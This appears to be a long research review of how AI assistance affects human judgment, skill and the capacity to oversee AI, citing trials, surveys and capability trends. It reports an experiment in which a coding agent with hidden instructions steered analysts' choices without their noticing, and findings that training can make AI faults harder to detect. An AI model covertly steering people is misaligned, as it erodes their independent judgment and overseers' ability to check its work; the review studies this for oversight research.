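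They recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, analysing data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative wanted to know whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it. On the way to a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

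- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' results directly, with statistical adjustments, or compare how their results changed over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

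KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts took an AI agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that it had no influence. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a position, they switched in 60% of cases. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had instructions to take a side.

The agent's stated preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But earlier choices can still lead an analyst to a particular recommendation, even if the analyst makes the final decision freely. The sides the agent had drawn on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

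Afterwards, just over half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have known that it influenced them, since people who are asked to justify a choice don't necessarily say where they got their reasons. But a manager who read their explanations would have had little chance of noticing that the agent had shaped the work.

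The agent did this without deceiving anyone. On 77% of the choices, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. It seldom explained why a competent person might prefer the other option, and the analysts seldom asked. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the choices they neither took a position nor requested alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion until the agent gave them one.

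The trial had only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after 17 people had started. An ordinary agent also has no instructions to argue for one side. Without such instructions, Claude still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Real users are therefore probably influenced less strongly, but all in the same direction.

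Working with the agent also had benefits. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Access to the agent was not randomised, since the coin flips decided only which options it favoured, so the people who worked alone may have differed in skill or effort. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the general finding that AI help raises the quality of people's work. The agent probably prevented many coding errors while also making most of the choices that a reader would assume the analyst had made.

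### Whether expertise protects people

In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the AI agent's influence, according to IT Home. The trial had 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But research on older forms of advice gives little reason to think that experts are immune. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' valuations of houses as strongly as students' valuations. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the features of the house.

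Skilled people can also lose more, because they have more independent ability to give up. The same article reports on 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. The group was small, and if the researchers ranked the readers by the same unaided readings, some decline would be expected by chance, because top scorers on one test tend to do slightly worse on the next. Still, the effect was in the same direction as in the Google DeepMind study, where the most practised fact-checkers became less accurate when they saw the AI's full output.

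On some tasks, professionals do keep judging for themselves. Bono (2025), of Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of an agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and did not simply approve the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious.

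Microsoft was testing its own product, but the result is plausible. When the agent flags an email, the analyst is prompted to look closely and can inspect the sender and links herself. Over-reliance is more dangerous when the agent marks a real attack as harmless. Analysts save so much time by concentrating on flagged emails, which leaves them less attention for the ones the agent has cleared.

### When it is rational to defer

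Accepting every answer from a more accurate AI often gives the best score, so it would be unfair to call everyone in these studies gullible.

Probability theory shows when disagreement is worthwhile. Take a question with two options and an AI that is right with probability *p*. An evaluator notices something that counts against its answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the AI is wrong:

odds that it is wrong = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *L*

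Here *L* is how many times more likely she is to notice such a thing when the AI is wrong than when it is right. To be right as often as possible, she should overrule the AI only when these odds exceed 1, that is, when *L* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Accuracy of the AI | *L* needed to overrule it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The people who questioned GPT-3.5 failed this test. They rejected 37.5% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones, so their rejections had an *L* of about 2, which is too low when the AI is 75% accurate. They corrected 72 wrong answers but lost about 100 correct ones. With the same skill, they would have improved on an AI that was right 60% of the time.

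As with chess engines, the better the AI, the stronger the evidence a person needs to overrule it. If a model is right 99% of the time, that evidence must be almost conclusive, such as a failed test or a quotation that is missing from its source.

If approving a bad output is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the evaluator should reject at a tenth of the *L* in the table. For an AI with 95% accuracy, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9, so people with an *L* of 2 are just good enough to be worth listening to. Someone inspecting an agent's plans should therefore disagree with the AI far more often than someone who only wants to get the most quiz questions right.

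Deference also seems reasonable in Anthropic's trial, but for a different reason. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who sided with the agent made no error and was not over-relying on it, since over-reliance requires the AI to be wrong. The harm appears only across many analysts. If 20 teams study the same question, each can reasonably accept the agent's preferred method, and a reader will see 20 studies that agree. The researchers warn of this false consensus, and of its effect on AI safety research if reviewers of AI systems take their methods from those same systems.

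### What deference removes

An evaluator who defers to the AI has to know *p*, how often the AI is right, and she cannot learn it by deferring. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was usually right because researchers with an answer key had told them so. For a new model doing new work, the figure has to come from people or tests that judged its outputs independently. If every evaluator accepts every answer, the records will show 100% agreement whether the model is right 95% of the time or 60%. They will also show 100% agreement if the model gets worse, or if it behaves well on ordinary tasks and badly on a few important ones.

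Developers also treat a person's approval as a second opinion, but it is worth less as one if the model's answer influenced it. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of unaided people and a model were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). Unaided people therefore complemented Sonnet better than another leading model did, although they were slightly less accurate overall. When people had Top-N help, the share of items that both they and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to nearly 28%. These cases are the worst for oversight because neither answer gives anyone a reason to check again.

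Help can also make such errors harder to notice afterwards. Raters with subtask help were more confident, so a rule that picked the more confident of the two answers picked theirs more often. The picked answers were half a point less accurate than with unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, and testing this on answers where the AI is confident but wrong. A developer could also record each person's first answer as an independent measurement, and let the final decision follow the AI whenever the calculation above favours it. This would keep the accuracy gained by deferring to the AI while still letting the developer see where people disagree with it.

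However, people who have to commit to a judgement first need more time, and in Anthropic's trial many analysts seem to have had no opinion to record. Unaided judgement is also unreliable on hard problems. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters still missed more than 60% of the models' errors, and that share will grow if models improve and people do not.

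## When using AI builds skill and when it erodes it

Asking people for their own judgement before they see an AI's is useful only while that judgement is good. Most experiments on AI assistance tested people in short sessions with the AI available, so they don't measure how regular use affects unaided ability. Go professionals choose better moves on their own after years of training with an engine. But someone who lets an AI do the work gets less practice, and may do worse once it is gone. Researchers can tell learning from dependence only by testing people again without the AI.

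### Endoscopists who had got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced such software, which switched on and off automatically from day to day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed in the three months before the software was introduced with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

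The share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the software caused the decline, a few months of using it weakened the skills of endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study had no comparison group that never received the software, so some other change may have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, though other differences could still have played a part. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't decline, averaging 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence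 that clinicians lose skill in this way.

A trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

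| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group kept almost none of its gain once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, though they had expected the gain to last. The unadjusted rates make it look as if part of the gain remained because three members with below-average detection rates performed 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 in the last.

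The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the polyps they missed may have been smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline among its six experienced endoscopists. It is therefore unclear whether routine use of this software harms unaided detection, but neither study shows that anyone learned from it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better when working independently. The study included only six people, so individual talent could explain the result.

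### Chatbots that give answers or hints

The software in these studies marks a spot for the doctor to judge, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task, leaving its user less to practise. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. While practising mathematics, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that offered hints without revealing the answer, and a third worked without AI. All of them then took a test on their own. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI.

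| | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | about the same |

The practice results alone would have suggested that both chatbots were helping. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, including the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researcher's university. An evaluator who overestimates her own skill in this way would not know when to stop relying on it.

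The tutor version prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those without AI, although they solved more than twice as many practice problems. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) provides better evidence that AI can teach. Its 274 participants worked on algebra or statistics problems and were randomly assigned to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant.

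So AI can improve unaided performance, at least in elementary subjects where human tutors can do the same. It is less certain that stronger models teach better. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, possibly because the coursework rarely needed the newer version's abilities. Someone learning to judge research-level work might benefit more from a stronger model, but the studies of schools and universities cannot show this.

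### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers who check AI-written code need to understand the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, all the participants took a quiz without AI.

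InfoQ (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The difference in Shen and Tamkin's paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that an evaluator of code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned how the library works by fixing these errors themselves.

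Results within the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of these participants into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
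| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use an AI and still learn. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. Shen and Tamkin also gave the quiz right after the two short tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about skills that take months to develop.

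In the study's early trials on one online platform, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked the recordings. Other experiments that only ask online participants to work alone may overestimate what people can do without AI.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether even 15 minutes with AI has an effect. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had a chatbot that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. The chatbot group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), although wrong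 answers carried no penalty.

Much of this gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers, so that group kept more of them. A second experiment based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

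In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot. This matches what Shen and Tamkin found, and it has the same weakness. People who had the chatbot but said they did not use it scored 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it, so people who used the AI differently evidently differed in other ways too.

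Convenience may also affect how people use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that such experiments find that people's unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how they interact with the AI, but do not prove that AI is eroding learning across society.

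### What tournament players do differently

Go and chess professionals have become better at playing without AI, even though they train with much stronger AI than these participants had. Several features of the professionals' training could explain the difference, though the evidence for each is uneven.

A professional has to choose her own moves in a match and can consult the engine only afterwards, so she finds out where her judgement was wrong. The Turkish experiment is the closest randomised test of trying first, because students who could not get the answer from the tutor had to work it out. However, it compared giving hints with giving answers. None of these studies varied only whether people tried before or after seeing the answer, so the value of trying first remains a plausible conjecture for AI assistance.

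Players also get quick and mostly reliable feedback from the engine and the result of the game, while an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually has no way of finding out. But feedback may do little for people who don't make their own attempts. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after each wrong answer, but people who copied the chatbot's answers made few mistakes to learn from. Berger and colleagues found that feedback correlated with better performance by human–AI teams, but this was performance with the AI present.

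Explanations from an AI seem less necessary for building skill than one might expect. Go professionals improved with engines that don't explain their moves. Players may learn more by working out the reasons themselves, as Shin Jin-seo does, than by reading an explanation. The programmers who asked for explanations did well, but they chose to ask, so the explanations may not be why. An evaluator who has to justify her verdicts to others would still need the reasons, even if she could learn to judge correctly without them.

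Finally, players regularly perform without help. The closest parallel outside board games is competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce any ban on AI. A pattern in practice records that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern did better than other entrants when working without AI. The study's explanation is that such contests select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The prospect of a contest without AI might also encourage people to practise that way, but the data are observational and cannot separate the two explanations.

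Regularly working without AI is probably not enough by itself to maintain a skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their endoscopists still performed nearly half of colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI caused the decline in detection, this unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work may maintain a skill only when people also learn what they missed, but no one has tested this.

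Motivation also differs. A professional player's career depends on playing well without an engine. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether or not they solved the problems, and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the loss for someone who wants to learn. But evaluators often have to work quickly too, and they usually keep their AI assistant, so they resemble the participants more than the players in this respect.

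### Where future experts will come from

Oversight also depends on future experts. Specialists write the answer keys for tests of AI and train other evaluators. They learned their own skills on simple tasks that AI can now do.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. Of those asked, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. More than three quarters had lost some motivation for research because of AI, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). More than half of those who used AI in their research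 did not enjoy it.

The survey spread through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an "informal temperature check". Respondents who said they were less likely to stay have also not necessarily decided to leave. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

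The written answers describe both learning and dependence. One respondent no longer had to wait for an adviser to clear up questions about a paper and understood papers much faster. Another sometimes let AI explain an argument step by step and found that each explanation made the next argument harder to work through alone. A third rarely got stuck anymore but had missed obvious ideas, because it was hard to look for a sixth approach after the AI had suggested five.

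One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could now do such work, but the respondent thought supervisors should still give it to students, because the project had given the respondent experience and a mentor. A supervisor who gives the calculation to an AI gets the result sooner, but the student loses the training.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents similarly said that they learned fewer new programming languages with AI, or learned them more superficially. The study suggests that they are instead getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, but it is unclear whether these skills help them notice subtle errors in code written in a language they barely know.

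Any shortage of experts would probably take years to appear. Today's senior mathematicians and programmers learned their work before AI could do it for them, and they can still check much of its output. Their successors may be less able to do this, even if just as many people hold the same job titles.

Universities could respond by testing students in person more often. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that departments rely less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. Like a tournament, an oral examination gives students a reason to learn something they can use without AI. It also takes a lot of staff time. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) suggests that AI might one day conduct such examinations, but the AI would then have to judge understanding reliably.

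### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents damages the skills needed to supervise them. Agents carry out many steps and produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them. The person has to approve one request after another and stops paying close attention. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses the knowledge she would need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The operator of a reliable machine has to intervene only in rare and difficult cases, and relying on the machine has left her badly prepared for them.

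Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could feed back into training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired person who accepts any fluent summary teaches the system to write fluent summaries. The system's output then becomes easier to approve and harder to examine, which weakens oversight further. Wen and colleagues showed that training can exploit the limits of hurried raters. Mitchell and colleagues predict that it also makes those limits worse over time, but they do not test this.

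Their argument combines fatigue, which people recover from with rest, and loss of skill, which can last. Evidence of lasting loss is limited. Most of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked AI output, and the Norwegian trial found no loss. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study did judge AI output, and the later group did better than the first, through practice or selection. So overseeing AI doesn't always make people worse at it, although these raters checked single sentences rather than a long series of actions by an agent.

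Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt.

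They propose remedies for developers and the organisations that use agents. People would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or decide whether to see it at all. Organisations would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for volume and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

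The evidence for these remedies is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people think before they see or accept an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, though users tended to like such systems less. That research concerns people's decisions in the moment, not whether they keep their skills for years. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for breaks, rotation and practice without AI on other kinds of automated work, and present no trial with people who oversee AI agents. The Polish endoscopists may have lost some skill even though they alternated between working with and without AI, which is a reason for caution.

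Another proposal is for organisations to measure the problem by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many the reviewer catches. If her catch rate falls, she may need a break or more training. Telling her which errors she missed would also give her the feedback that endoscopists lack. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing more carefully. Someone must also be able to create realistic errors, so the method can test only for kinds of mistakes that people already know about.

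## Whether human evaluation can keep pace with AI

Breaks, practice without AI and planted errors might preserve reviewers' skills, but AI keeps improving in the meantime. The weak form of the fixed-evaluator assumption holds that AI improves faster than people learn. If that is true, a pessimist can argue that people will be able to judge a smaller and smaller share of what AI produces, until they can no longer supervise it. AI assistance can prevent this only if people have good reason to trust the assistant.

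### How quickly AI tasks are getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI ability grows. It estimates how long a skilled person needs to complete each task in a large set, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

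With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks AI can complete become about ten times as long each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to check one of the longest tasks AI can do today, and that checking time grows in proportion to task length. In a year, checking one of the longest tasks would take her ten hours at her current speed, or five if she had become twice as fast. To keep it to one hour, she would have to become ten times as fast every year.

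AI progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. AI can also help people learn, but the trials of AI tutoring found effects much smaller than a doubling.

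### What task length leaves out

A time horizon measures how long work takes to do, which can be very different from how long it takes to check. A 27-hour programming job may end in a small fix that a test confirms within a minute. Someone can choose between two research projects in twenty minutes, but it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

METR's figures for long tasks also come mainly from work that a computer can score. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in these fields because software can verify the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The fastest measured growth is therefore in the work that depends least on human judgement.

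Models do less well where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of these methods useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Slower progress in such areas gives human evaluators more time to catch up, but AI also helps them less there, so they have to do more of the judging themselves.

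The horizons are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the tests contain few very long tasks and that the human times for these are often guesses. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

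However, the same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Today's leading models are well past the 30-minute mark, so the easy stretch below it cannot explain their recent gains.

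A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Naam's extrapolations use a general index of ability instead of direct tests of each model, and because some employee requests may be impossible. But evaluators also deal with vague and badly specified requests, so internal data may describe their work better than METR's tests do.

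The pessimistic calculation depends on how quickly the tasks people delegate to AI get longer. Cotra notes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If delegated tasks grow at that rate, they become less than four times as long each year, and a reviewer who doubles her speed every year still needs more time per task, though less than twice as much. If delegated tasks double in length only once a year, she keeps up.

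### When the AI makes better decisions than its reviewer

Reviewing an AI's decisions is harder when the AI is better at making them than the reviewer is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and people design experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of scientific judgement. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or person under test decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

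Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

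The quality of the final results has risen much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, and ignoring how much computing the models used, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. That is growth of about 1.8 times in a year, compared with sixteen times for a doubling every three months. An evaluator who sees only finished results may therefore find that they arrive much faster but become harder to judge only gradually.

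The experts were also still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A reviewer who knows this can check whether a model's report includes repeated experiments, even if she could not have designed better experiments herself. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 model submissions. None contained a component without precedent in the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. This probably also helps reviewers, because they can compare each component with published work.

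TasteVal's problems are easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of them, Claude Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Experts did not attempt these versions, and their efficiency might have dropped just as much.

### How much work reviewers can get through

People have usually improved more slowly than AI, as they did in chess. But past rates of human learning can be a poor guide to future ones. Go professionals hardly improved for decades, then improved within a few years of having strong AI to learn from. Evaluators may make a similar jump, though to match METR's trend they would need a far larger one every year.

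An organisation can also hire more reviewers. This works for a while, but if the amount of work to review grows tenfold each year, it will grow a thousandfold in three years, and there are not a thousand times as many specialists to hire.

AI outputs are growing in both number and length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that they contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. If an engineer's agents produce three times as many changes next year, and each takes her five times as long to check even after she doubles her speed, reviewing them all will take 15 times as long. If she spends the same number of hours on review as she does now, she will get through about 7% of the work.

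A human evaluator may not need to read everything that AI agents produce. If she checks 300 outputs chosen at random and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the outputs are faulty, because a fault rate of 1% would leave a sample of 300 clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample of 300 is enough whether the agents produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. Growth in the number of outputs therefore doesn't by itself prevent human oversight.

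Sampling has limits, however. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, she would have to check about 30,000. She may also fail to recognise some faults. If she catches only 40%, a little more than the unaided raters caught in Shi and colleagues' study, she needs to check about 750 outputs instead of 300 to rule out a 1% fault rate. And a sample only provides an estimate of the work's average quality, so a particular dangerous change could still take effect.

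Someone also has to create the tests that measure an AI's ability, and these cost more when the tasks are longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the tasks were ten times as long, this would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 specialists working full time for a year.

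### When checking is easier than producing

These calculations mostly assume that checking work takes a fixed share of the time needed to do it, but people often need much less time than that. A school timetable may take days to construct, but anyone can quickly check that no teacher has two classes at once. The table shows what happens if tasks become ten times as long each year but checking time grows more slowly.

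| Checking time grows in proportion to | Increase in checking time per year | The same for a reviewer who doubles her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 10 times | 5 times |
| The square root of task length | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| The cube root of task length | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Nothing (it stays constant) | none | half the time |

The reviewer almost keeps up if checking time grows with the cube root of task length. When a program such as Lean checks a proof, people only have to read the statement and its definitions, which may stay the same length as proofs get longer. Some plans for oversight depend on checking being easier than doing the work. In easy-to-hard generalisation, for example, researchers train AI evaluators on easier problems and then use them on harder ones.

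But checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it. Suppose the AI's answer is that no timetable can satisfy all the school's requirements. A valid timetable would refute this at once, but if none exists, the school may have to repeat most of the AI's search to be sure. People who check AI output often face claims like this, such as that a program has no security holes or that a literature review omits nothing important. A critic can prove that a program has a hole by pointing to it, but failing to find one does not prove that the program is secure.

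Decisions are also difficult to evaluate. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models chose experiments well, the final scores took minutes to calculate but could not show whether someone else would have made better choices with the same resources. To find that out, they had to pay experts to attempt the same problems, at an average cost of $9,123 per attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282.

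Training can also weaken the advantage of checking. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make faults harder to detect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which presents tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reviewers cannot count on following the model's thinking.

### Using each AI to judge the next

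People might not have to keep pace with the newest AI if they had AI help they could trust. They would first check a modest system thoroughly. Once they trusted it, it would help them judge a somewhat stronger one, which would help with the next, so they would never have to judge a system far beyond their own ability. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal of this kind, recursive reward modelling, in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable systems.

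Errors accumulate over a chain of steps. If each step works 95% of the time and the steps succeed or fail independently, a chain of ten steps works only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

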